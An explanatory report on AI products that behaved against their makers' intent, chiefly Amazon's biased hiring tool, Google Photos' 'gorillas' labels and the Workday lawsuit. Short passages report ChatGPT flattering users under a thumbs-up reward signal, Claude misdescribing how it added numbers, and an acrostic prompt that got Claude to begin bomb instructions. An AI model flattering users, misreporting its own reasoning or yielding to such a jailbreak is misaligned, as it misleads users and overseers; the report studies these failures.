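# When AI products did what their makers did not intend: biased hiring tools, mislabelled photos and offensive chatbots

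## What it means to control an AI system, and what counts as a failure

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that used to require human judgement, such as ranking job applications, sorting photographs or holding a conversation. Since 2014 several large technology companies have built AI systems that did things the companies had not intended. Amazon's experimental hiring tool marked down women. Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist abuse within a day of its launch, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. Some people take these cases as proof that developers have little direct control over what they build. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "control" means and what sort of failure each case was.

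"Operator", from here on, means the company that builds or runs an AI system and answers for what it does.

### How a learned system gets its behaviour

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. To score résumés, for example, a programmer could write one rule that adds a point for each year of experience and another that adds two points for a relevant degree. If the scores turned out to be unfair, a colleague could read the code and find the rule at fault.

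A learned system starts from examples instead. The firm might collect ten thousand old résumés, with a record of who got the job, and run a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's scores match the old decisions as closely as possible. The program then uses those numbers to score new applicants. If the firm hired few women in the past, a phrase that appears mainly on women's résumés, such as the name of a women's college, may well get a negative number. The phrase is a proxy, a feature that stands in for another one, in this case the applicant's sex. The procedure found it without anyone looking for it or writing a rule to mark down women.

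Chatbots get their behaviour in a similar way, on a far larger scale. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) says that making ChatGPT is more like training a dog than like ordinary programming, and describes two stages. In pre-training, the model (the learned core of the chatbot) learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. It picks up grammar, facts and some of the writers' prejudices. In fine-tuning, human reviewers rate sample answers according to the company's guidelines, and further training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they rated highly. Because the reviewers see only a sample, the company relies on the model to generalise from their ratings to everything else.

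It is hard to work out from a trained model's numbers how it reaches its answers. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, looked inside one of its models to see how it adds 36 and 59. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports two calculations running side by side, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. Nobody at the company had designed either. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method children learn at school, which it had not used. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand how its models do most of what they do, and tracing how a model handled even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work.

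Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (2026) correctly observes that Grok contains no readable lines of code telling it to praise Hitler. The article goes on to argue that such systems are beyond reliable control, but the observation alone does not establish this. It shows only that operators cannot fix the problem by deleting a line of code, and they have other means of control.

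### Data, signal, filters, instructions

An operator can shape a learned system through its training data, its training signal, filters and instructions.

The operator first chooses the training data. It can drop material it does not want the system to imitate, add examples of groups that rarely appear, or delete a sensitive field such as sex. But it cannot decide in advance which patterns the system will learn from the resulting data. Even after the field for sex is deleted, the name of a women's college can still reveal an applicant's sex, and no one can read billions of sentences to check what else the data contains.

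The training signal is the measure of success that training pushes the system toward. For the résumé program, it was agreement with old hiring decisions. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, each with its own weight. Choosing what to reward gives the operator a lot of power, but a reward is only a stand-in for what the operator wants. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped produce a version of ChatGPT that flattered people and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that a model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then fail in situations unlike those it was trained on.

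A filter is a separate check that blocks certain inputs or outputs. It is the most predictable tool an operator has, because a blocked word does not appear. In 2024 Google's machine-written summaries above its search results gave some users absurd answers. The company responded partly by no longer showing summaries for certain kinds of question, according to *AI Overviews*, a post on its blog. A filter cannot block something nobody thought to cover. It also leaves the system behind it unchanged, so it is usually a patch (a change that only stops a bad output from appearing) and seldom a repair (a change that removes the cause).

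Operators instruct a chatbot mostly through a system prompt, standing text placed before the user's words. This text can be changed quickly. When OpenAI noticed the flattery, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, whereas the return to the earlier version of the model began on Monday and took about a day. But the model has to interpret the prompt, and users also give instructions, which may conflict with the operator's. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by who gave them, with the company's own hard rules on top. Because the model learns this ranking through training, how reliably it follows instructions depends on how well that training worked.

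Each of these tools is limited because nobody can foresee every input. OpenAI gave this as the reason its reviewers work from broad categories instead of detailed instructions for every case. *AI Failures* (Banerjee and Chanda, 2020) compares the developer's position to a contract, which cannot provide for every contingency either. The paper adds that companies in a hurry to release a product consider too few scenarios. The distinction matters when judging a particular case, because more time would have solved the problem of haste but might not have helped with inputs nobody could foresee.

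### Direct control and operator intent

"Direct control" has no settled technical meaning, and even "control" is hard to define. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that regulators and researchers use "control" interchangeably with "oversight", and they found similar confusion in writing on company management. From that literature they take a definition of control dating from 1981, as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action".

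This report uses "direct control" more narrowly, to mean the operator's ability to decide a system's behaviour through data, training, filters and instructions. A company that can take its chatbot offline within the hour has at least some control over it by the 1981 definition, but it has direct control only to the extent that it could decide beforehand what the chatbot would say. Similarly, a television producer can cut a live broadcast but does not decide what the guest says. Direct control also comes in degrees. A company may have a great deal of it over whether a chatbot uses a particular slur and rather little over whether it flatters people.

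Manheim and Homewood place control before or during use, and argue that it requires either limits defined in advance or a person judging on the spot. Engineers can define such limits for a car engine's fuel injection pump because they know the whole system and every situation it will face. Manheim and Homewood think that designing adequate limits is impossible when the context keeps changing or nothing confines what the system may do. A public chatbot is close to this case. Still, they count system prompts and training on human feedback as real controls, and if a user gets around one, they class it as a failed control rather than an absence of control. On their view, a scandal alone therefore does not show a general lack of control.

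Operator intent is what the company meant the system to do, as shown by its design, instructions and statements. The best evidence of intent is a document written before the problem arose. OpenAI has published such a document, the Model Spec, since 2024, partly so that outsiders can tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully match the document, sometimes only because training has not caught up with the latest version. Amazon's tool, Google Photos and Tay had no comparable public document, so outsiders have to infer intent from the product's evident purpose and from what the company said afterwards, when it had good reason to disown the result.

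### Errors, failures of intent, careless requests and misuse

A photo app that labels a husky as a wolf has made an ordinary error, because the operator knew that the app would get some share of pictures wrong.

Suppose an insurer tells its developers to keep age out of decisions on claims. They delete the date of birth, but the system learns to reject people who give a landline number, most of whom are old. The system's behaviour is contrary to the operator's intent, even though the insurer took a step to prevent it.

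If a shop tells its chatbot to make sure that every customer leaves happy, and the chatbot promises a full refund to anyone who complains, the chatbot has followed its instructions. The fault lies in the shop's careless request. Rotner, Hodge and Danley (2020), in *AI Fails*, see something similar in Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which in their view met its learning objective but still caused problems that Microsoft had to deal with.

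Finally, a swindler has a writing assistant draft a polite letter about an overdue account and sends it out under a bank's name. The assistant worked as it would for anyone. This is misuse by others, which Banerjee and Chanda leave out of their review of AI failures.

Misuse by a user is also a failure of intent when the operator had trained the system to refuse. Anthropic studied an example of both, in which a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of an odd phrase. Claude put the letters together, began to give instructions, and refused only after finishing a sentence, partly because its learned tendency to finish a grammatical sentence outweighed its learned tendency to refuse.

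Blame is a separate matter. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, call a failure accidental if no one could reasonably have foreseen it and negligent if someone could have. Their other two classes cover failures that people cause on purpose, with or without malice. They class the Google Photos labels as negligent and Tay as accidental. The reason for Tay's milder label is not obvious, and they concede that such judgements are partly subjective. Negligence does not show that an operator lacked control, because the operator may have had the means and not used them.

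### Tests before release

Operators have several ways to look for faults before releasing a new version to everyone. An offline evaluation runs the system on a fixed set of inputs, without real users, so that the operator can score one version against another. In an expert trial, people who know how the system should behave use it and report what seems wrong; OpenAI informally calls this a "vibe check". In red teaming, staff or invited outsiders deliberately try to make the system misbehave. An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares their ratings and habits. It is the only one of these tests that involves the public, so some users can encounter a fault before the operator has found it.

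### Where the evidence comes from

Specialist investigators examine air crashes and publish their findings, but most AI incidents get no such investigation. The public record of these incidents comes from companies, journalists and users.

Only the company has the logs and earlier versions of its system, so its post-mortem, the account it writes after the event, ought to be the best source. OpenAI's post-mortem on ChatGPT's flattery is unusually full. In it, the company gives dates, identifies the new training signal, and admits that some testers had felt something was off before the launch. Still, OpenAI chose what to include, and outsiders cannot check it. Most accounts are much thinner. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news reports and then held 962 incidents. Among the reports that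 its editors had tagged as responses, only five were official statements volunteered by a responsible company, including Microsoft's on Tay and Google's on its chatbot Gemini. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to learn but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

Anonymous sources can fill part of that gap. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. As Potter explains in *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink*, a guide to using anonymous sources, the reporter knows who the sources are but the reader does not. The reader therefore cannot tell whether a source attended the meetings or held a grudge. The Associated Press warns that sceptics can dismiss such reporting as fake, but cannot easily dismiss checkable facts from named people.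 Five sources are much better than one if they did not all hear the story from the same colleague.

Users' screenshots spread quickly and are easy to forge. In 2024 one of Google's search summaries did draw on a satirical article to answer how many rocks a person should eat. Other screenshots showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant, but Google says those summaries never appeared. Even a genuine screenshot may leave out the conversation that led to the answer, and it doesn't show how often such answers occur. Google said its summaries violated its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced a summary, but that figure covers harmful or obscene material and would exclude most answers that were merely silly.

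Incident databases gather all this in one place and have the same faults. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that by that year the AI Incident Database had 1,460 entries and a similar monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had 9,218. An event is included only if someone notices the harm, recognises AI as the cause, keeps a record and tells somebody who publishes it. A shocking answer from an American chatbot easily meets these conditions, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably does not. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) also acknowledges that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

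The entries also lack activity logs and system details, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), so anyone assigning a cause has to work from public information. One chatbot that insulted minorities was labelled "distributional bias", which is too broad to show whether, for example, poor instructions to the human raters were to blame. Legal duties to report incidents may not help the public much. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to pool those reports or share them publicly. They also warn that a rising count doesn't necessarily mean systems are becoming more harmful, because the count also rises when more people use them or journalists take more interest.

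## Learning from past decisions: Amazon's hiring tool

In 2014 Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, to automate the search for new staff. The company's workforce was about to more than triple, reaching 575,700 by 2018. One of the five people who spoke to Dastin said that everyone wanted an engine that would take in 100 résumés and return the best five, whom Amazon would then hire. The team's software was supposed to crawl the web for people worth recruiting, and it gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon.

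The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location. It trained them on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men, and taught each model to recognise some 50,000 terms from them. The models gave little weight to skills that were common among the applicants, such as writing computer code, presumably because these did not help to tell one applicant from another. Verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers use more often, raised a candidate's score. The word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", lowered it, as did a degree from either of two women's colleges that the sources did not name.

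By 2015 Amazon knew that its scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. It edited the programs to treat these particular terms as neutral, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. Executives eventually lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It kept a much reduced version of the software for routine tasks such as removing duplicate profiles. One source said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, with a focus on diversity.

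### Biased, and also bad at the job

Retellings of the story usually leave out that the tool was bad at finding suitable people. According to Dastin's sources, faults in the underlying data meant that the models often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs, and the results were almost random when Amazon closed the project. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* doesn't mention this. It says that Amazon used the tool to select candidates from 2014 to early 2017 and gave it up because the company could not rule out further discrimination. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, doesn't mention it either, and says that the project ended after only a year. An employer has no use for a tool that recommends unsuitable people, even if it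 treats men and women alike. The popular version, in which Amazon gave up a working product because it was sexist, therefore goes further than the evidence.

The tool could be both biased and nearly random because its scores most likely depended on the applicant's choice of words but had little to do with who could do the job. Truly random scores would have favoured nobody. With 500 models, some may also have been biased and others merely useless.

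It is less clear whether Amazon ever "deployed" the tool. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them. In an early version of Dastin's story, Amazon declined to comment on the tool, saying only that it was committed to diversity and equality. A later version adds the company's statement that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Amazon did not elaborate, and it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

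Both accounts could be true if recruiters used the list to find people to approach and then judged those people in the usual way. But recruiters might never have contacted a woman whom the software ranked low, so Amazon's denial doesn't show that the tool affected nobody. The tool is best described as an internal trial that recruiters could see. Dastin's report identifies no one who missed out on a job because of it.

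### How an ordinary word becomes a proxy

Simple arithmetic shows how a word can become a proxy for gender. Suppose a firm has 1,000 old résumés, 900 from men and 100 from women. It hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women, or 19% of all applicants. The word "women's" appears on 30 of the women's résumés, and the firm hired three of those applicants. A program that looks for words associated with being hired will find a hiring rate of 10% for "women's", against 19% overall, and give the word a negative weight.

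The firm notices and deletes the word. But half of the men and a fifth of the women had written "executed" on their résumés, and the program can still use that difference.

| Group of résumés | Number | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Women | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| With "women's" | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| With "executed" | 470 | 92 | 19.6% |
| Without "executed" | 530 | 98 | 18.5% |

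The firm hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women, whether or not they used the verb "executed". But people who used it were hired slightly more often overall because a larger share of them were men, which is the only reason the program rewards the verb.

The gap for one word is only about one percentage point, but many such words together can reveal an applicant's sex. Suppose ten verbs follow the same pattern as "executed", and that within each sex, using one of them has no bearing on using another. About 11 of the 100 women would use none of the ten, and only about one of the 900 men. A résumé without any of these verbs is very probably a woman's and, judging by the firm's old decisions, has a just under 11% chance of success, close to the rate for women. For these applicants, the ten verbs are nearly as informative as a field for sex, and each of Amazon's models had some 50,000 terms.

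### Did the tool fail, or learn what it was given?

Dastin reported that the models learned from patterns in old résumés, but did not say what Amazon counted as a good result. Privacy International assumes the models were trained to predict past hiring decisions, while Goodman assumes the software looked for people who resembled Amazon's existing engineers.

These targets produce bias in different ways. In the invented example, the tool penalises "women's" because the firm hired women at half the rate of men. If it had hired 20% of both, the word would on average carry no penalty, however few women had applied. If the target is resemblance to existing staff, a shortage of women is enough to create the penalty, because a word that few employees used makes an applicant look less like them. The usual explanation of the Amazon case, that most of the résumés came from men, is therefore complete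 only if the tool scored applicants on their resemblance to existing staff.

Small samples are also more affected by chance. Even if the firm's true hiring rate for women were 20%, a batch of 30 résumés from women would produce three hires or fewer about one time in eight. A program with tens of thousands of terms will find many rare words that appear linked to success or failure only by chance. This may partly explain why Amazon's results were close to random, although the number of résumés behind each model is not public.

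In the example, a program that marks down "women's" predicts the old decisions slightly better than one that ignores the word, so the penalty is a success by the standard used in training. Goodman says that such tools do not remove human bias and "are merely laundering it through software". Amazon's edits suggest that it did not want this result. At first, the team made a careless request by asking for more of what it already had. Once Amazon had tried to remove the bias and could not be sure it had succeeded, the case was closer to that of the insurer whose program inferred age from a landline number.

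Amazon's tool seems to have learned the bias in the company's past hiring decisions but little of the judgement behind them. If it had learned those decisions well, it would presumably have found plenty of qualified men, but its results were close to random.

### Deleting words, changing the target, testing by group

Deleting words that reveal an applicant's gender does help. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied 709,000 résumés from IT firms. They trained models to predict gender from the text, removed the words that revealed it in repeated rounds, and then trained a screening program on what remained. The deletions removed much of the information about gender, but past a certain point the screening program performed worse, probably because some of the words that hint at gender also describe an applicant's skills.

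Résumé details that look neutral can still reveal an applicant's ethnicity or gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral résumés into 4,000 variants suggesting applicants of four ethnicities and two genders in Singapore. The variants differed in details that anonymised résumés usually keep, such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. A language model could infer ethnicity from the languages, while hobbies and activities helped it to infer gender. Asking the model to explain its choices sometimes appeared to increase the bias.

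*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found something similar in German résumés written by language models. Even after the researchers anonymised the résumés and replaced gendered wording, gender was easy to infer from a small, stable set of word choices that were neutral in themselves. Ethnicity was much harder to infer. These word choices may reflect how the models write, so the result may not apply to real applicants.

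None of this proves discrimination, because a program can have access to a clue and give it no weight. Deleting information restricts what goes into the program, but an employer needs to know whether equally good men and women get the same scores.

It would have helped if Amazon had trained its models to predict how well people did the job rather than who resembled earlier applicants. But an employer knows how well people perform only if it hired them. The invented firm has no record of how the 90 women it rejected would have performed, and its ratings of the ten it hired may come from the same managers who preferred men. The firm could instead ask applicants to do a sample of the work and have people mark it without seeing names. That costs money, which is perhaps why employers are tempted to use old decisions instead.

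The employer would also have to compare the program's scores and mistakes for men and women with similar qualifications. This requires a record of each applicant's sex, so a firm that removes sex from the training data must keep it elsewhere for the test. The employer would also have to check that the program's scores are accurate, because a program that chose applicants at random would still pass a test of equal treatment. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) measures both accuracy on real résumés and differences in outcome between groups, comparing several language models with a hiring model already in commercial use.

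### What audits of language models have found

Many employers now screen résumés with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These models learn mainly from general text rather than from one employer's past choices, so there is no particular reason to expect them to repeat Amazon's bias in the same form, and mostly they have not.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, invented candidates for 6,007 real American adverts for entry-level jobs. To test for gender bias, they compared 48,048 pairs of candidates per model, each a man and a woman with the same education and work history, differing only in name. The model acted as a hiring manager and judged candidates one at a time, answering yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview.

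GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes for men 1.92 percentage points more often than for women. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured distinctively White names by 2.12 points, compared with 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment at 108 large American companies. The later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured distinctively Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

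Gao and colleagues think that changes in the later stages of training probably explain the reversal. If so, developers can change this kind of bias substantially. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender. But the experiment did not test the cause, and the "before" half of the comparison includes only one model. Replacing a preference for men with a preference for women also doesn't solve the problem, because a man rejected because of his name has the same complaint as a woman rejected because of hers.

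Other audits have found bias against men. According to the survey of earlier work in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all favoured women. The same survey describes JobFair, a test that used real anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. Seven of ten models marked men down in at least one of these industries, and GPT-3.5 showed bias in all three. Gao and colleagues found the opposite tendency in GPT-3.5-turbo. The two audits used different materials and may have used different versions of the model, so it would be unwise to treat "favours men" as a fixed property of a system.

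The wording of a job advert can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Adverts in "agentic" language, which stresses drive and independence, lowered the models' scores for female candidates, and language about cooperation partly reversed the effect. An employer could therefore introduce bias just by rewriting a job description.

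*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared how models scored the same résumés with a male name, a female name and no name. One model gave an underqualified candidate lower scores when the résumé had a name of either gender. Another gave a well-qualified candidate higher scores with either kind of name, and a third did so only with female names. Averaging the results across models would hide these differences.

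Some of the alarming figures in this field may come from the tests themselves. *Beyond the Name* (2026) gave nine models 41,717 comparisons between two résumés. The models appeared to select one group at only 39% of the rate of another, but the gap came from the format of the question and the order of the résumés rather than from real bias. Gao and colleagues avoided the order problem by showing the models one candidate at a time, but they asked for a one-word answer to a short invented profile, which is quite different from how an employer would use such a system.

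### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, and its products include tools that compare applicants with job adverts. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the company in federal court in California. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with firms that used Workday's screening features and got none of them. The case now includes claims about race, sex, age and disability. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) calls the case the first of its kind to challenge such software broadly.

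The claims rest on "disparate impact", the legal idea that a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately screens out a protected group, even unintentionally. Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Goodman pointed out in discussing Amazon that such cases are rare because someone who never gets an interview can seldom tell which policy or program was responsible.

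In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to receive notice of the age claim and join it as a group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is close to plausibility. The order relies largely on the plaintiffs' allegations and does not find that Workday discriminated against anyone.

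One of those allegations closely resembles the Amazon case. The plaintiffs say that a Workday tool can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday replied in court that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI products, but at that point it offered no evidence for this. In June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities or illnesses through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. That decision, too, only lets the plaintiffs try to prove the claim.

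In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. The law firm Duane Morris summarised their statistics in its podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The plaintiffs say that rejection rates for Black applicants differed from the expected rate by more than 18 standard deviations, and those for women by more than 15. They also say that many rejections arrived at night or at weekends, which they believe suggests that no human had read the applications.

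A gap of 15 standard deviations is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small, and the software may not have caused it. With a million men and a million women, and about half of each group rejected, a difference of roughly one percentage point in rejection rates would be enough to produce that figure. The gap could come from the employers' own decisions or from differences in the jobs people applied for.

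Workday disputes the link to its software. It says its tools look only at qualifications and that it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the larger classes and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people at all, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused their rejections. It adds that in the plaintiffs' own declarations, applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. If the last comparison holds up, it would be strong evidence against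 the software having caused those rejections.

Workday said the expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. Testing by group is difficult in practice because it requires data on each applicant's group, and here the missing data concerned one of the main complaints. Workday had earlier told the court that its contracts normally bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data, although a court order can override them. Lin suggested using graduation years as a stand-in for age when notifying people, so a proxy may also help the applicants.

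The dispute also concerns who controls such a system. Amazon built its tool, supplied the data and employed the recruiters who saw the results. Workday makes its software, but hundreds of other companies decide whether to switch a feature on and what to do with its scores. Workday says its customers keep full control of hiring. Lin has accepted that if the software only applied criteria chosen by an employer, Workday would be no more liable than if the employer had sorted applicants by age in a spreadsheet. The plaintiffs say the software does more than this and takes part in the decision. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. Lin is due to hear both of the company's motions on 9 March 2027.

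## Rare errors with a high cost: Google Photos

Unlike Amazon's hiring tool, Google Photos mostly worked well. Google released the app in May 2015 to store people's pictures and sort them into folders such as "dogs" or "birthday party". It sorted them with a classifier, a system that gives each input, here a photo, one of a set of labels.

On Sunday 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software developer in Brooklyn, noticed that Google Photos had sorted his pictures into folders. Folders such as "skyscrapers", "airplanes" and "bikes" were correct, and the app had even recognised a graduation, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. But *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) reports that a folder labelled "gorillas" held more than 80 photos from a concert in Prospect Park. They showed a friend of Alciné's, and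 some also showed Alciné; both are Black. Metz writes that Alciné might have let a single wrong tag go, but not 80. He posted a screenshot on Twitter, where he expected a faster answer than he would get by complaining to the company.

Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, replied within about two hours. He wrote that this was "100% Not OK" and asked for permission to look at Alciné's account data. Google's first fix did not work, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015), so the company stopped labelling any photo "gorilla". The solution came 14 hours after the tweet, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). After this patch, the app no longer called the two friends gorillas, but Refinery29's *Google Sparks Outrage With Offensive, Racist Tags* (2015) noted that it still did not recognise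 them as people.

Google also promised longer-term work on a list of words to be careful about in photos of people and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The list would be of little use without the better recognition, because an app can withhold a word like "gorilla" from a photo of a person only if it detects the person, which Google Photos had failed to do in this case.

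### Was the app worse at recognising Black people?

*Google dev apologizes after Photos app tags black people as gorillas* (2015) reports Zunger's remark that the app had once had a major bug that tagged people of all races as dogs. A month before Alciné's post, the photo site Flickr had tagged both a Black man and a white woman as apes. Classifiers of that period therefore sometimes mislabelled people of any race as animals, and one folder of photos cannot show that Google's made this error more often with Black people.

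The better evidence came eight years later, in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told the newspaper that the training images had included too few Black people and that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its release. They were anonymous, but their account fits with Zunger's promise to improve the recognition of dark-skinned faces. It also fits with USA Today's report that African Americans were 2% of Google's workforce. At that rate, 100 employees picked at random to test the feature would have included about two African Americans.

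The dog bug and Flickr's mistakes are also relevant to whether Google was to blame. Google had already seen its own app mistake people for animals, so Scott and Yampolskiy's verdict of negligence seems right.

### Why training treats all mistakes alike

The app made many other mistakes, according to a reporter's account in Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People 'Gorillas'* (2015). It confused dogs with horses and clocks with hubcaps. It also labelled a picture of a friend's bloody elbow "food", but nobody demanded an apology for that mistake.

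Training typically penalizes a classifier for these mistakes in the same way. For each photo, the classifier divides 100% of probability among the possible labels, and the penalty depends on how much went to the correct one. A common formula is the natural logarithm of that probability, without the minus sign. If the photo shows a person and the classifier gave "person" 30%, the penalty is about 1.2, whether the other 70% went to "statue" or "gorilla". Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the average penalty over all the photos, so it doesn't prioritize removing one of these errors over the other.

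To people, these errors are very different. Alciné told WNYC that the comparison of Black people with apes goes back to slavery, and that of all the derogatory terms the app could have used, it had used that one. A collection of labelled photos shows gorillas and people, but not this history. The harm would therefore be unequal even if the classifier were equally accurate for everyone, since a white man labelled as a gorilla would probably find it funny.

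An operator can manually set how much harm a wrong label counts for. Suppose that finding a gorilla photo is worth 1 point to a user, and that calling a person a gorilla does 10,000 points of harm. If the only two possibilities are a gorilla and a person, the app should use the label only when a gorilla is at least 10,000 times as likely, a probability of about 99.99%. This works only if the classifier is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 when it gives that probability, which is hard to ensure for kinds of pictures that were rare in training, apparently including those of dark-skinned faces.

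Somebody also has to think of each offensive combination in advance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC that people would have to use thousands or millions of examples to explain to the machine why particular mistakes are wrong. He thought that companies using such systems would have to accept mistakes.

### Fifty errors in 100,000 photos

A company can easily overlook the problem. In a hypothetical test of 100,000 photos, 1,000 show dark-skinned people. The classifier mislabels 5% of those and 1% of the rest.

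| Photos | Number | Mislabelled | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned people | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 990 | 1% |
| All photos | 100,000 | 1,040 | 1.04% |

Overall accuracy is 98.96%, and it would be 99.01% without the 50 errors. A manager who looks only at the total will hardly notice a difference of 0.05 points. Engineers trying to raise the total may even neglect the problem, because cutting the errors on everything else by a tenth would remove 99 mistakes and improve the score about twice as much as getting every dark-skinned face right.

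The subgroup error rate, which is how often the system errs on one group of people or inputs, reveals the problem, at 5% against 1%. To calculate it, somebody has to record which test photos show dark-skinned people, much as an employer has to record applicants' sex to check a hiring program for bias.

But the subgroup error rate also has a weakness, because it still counts "statue" and "gorilla" as one error each. Suppose that the classifier uses the offensive label for one in every 1,000 photos of dark-skinned people. A test with 1,000 such photos would then miss the problem about 37% of the time. Errors like this also tend to cluster. Alciné's 80 photos were from one concert, presumably in similar light, and the classifier seems to have made much the same mistake repeatedly. A test with one portrait each of 1,000 people could easily miss whatever conditions at that concert caused the mistake.

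The size of the service makes the problem worse. Google said in 2025 that Google Photos had more than 1.5 billion monthly users and stored over 9 trillion photos and videos. If a tenth of those show dark-skinned people, an error rate of one in a billion would still produce 900 offensive labels.

### What testing by subgroup has found

The best-known test of this kind is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which examined three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo. It began when Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that a face-tracking program did not detect her face until she put on a white plastic mask.

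Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a new set of test photos, because the existing ones were mostly of light-skinned people. In Adience, a widely used collection, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin and only 7.4% were darker-skinned women. The researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared results for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

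The mix of faces in a test can hide a gap of this size. A program that got 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else wrong would be 96.7% accurate with Adience's mix of people. It would be 92% accurate with the parliamentarians, 21.3% of whom were darker-skinned women.

*Gender Shades* showed that large companies were selling image software with much higher error rates for some groups than for others. Those rates can't be applied directly to Google Photos, because the paper didn't test whether programs mistake people for animals, and its portraits, with steady light and people facing the camera, were much easier to classify than holiday snaps. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji later found that an Amazon service mistook darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time and made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected, in a blog post that Metz quotes, that the tests were "inconsistent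 with how the service is designed to be used".

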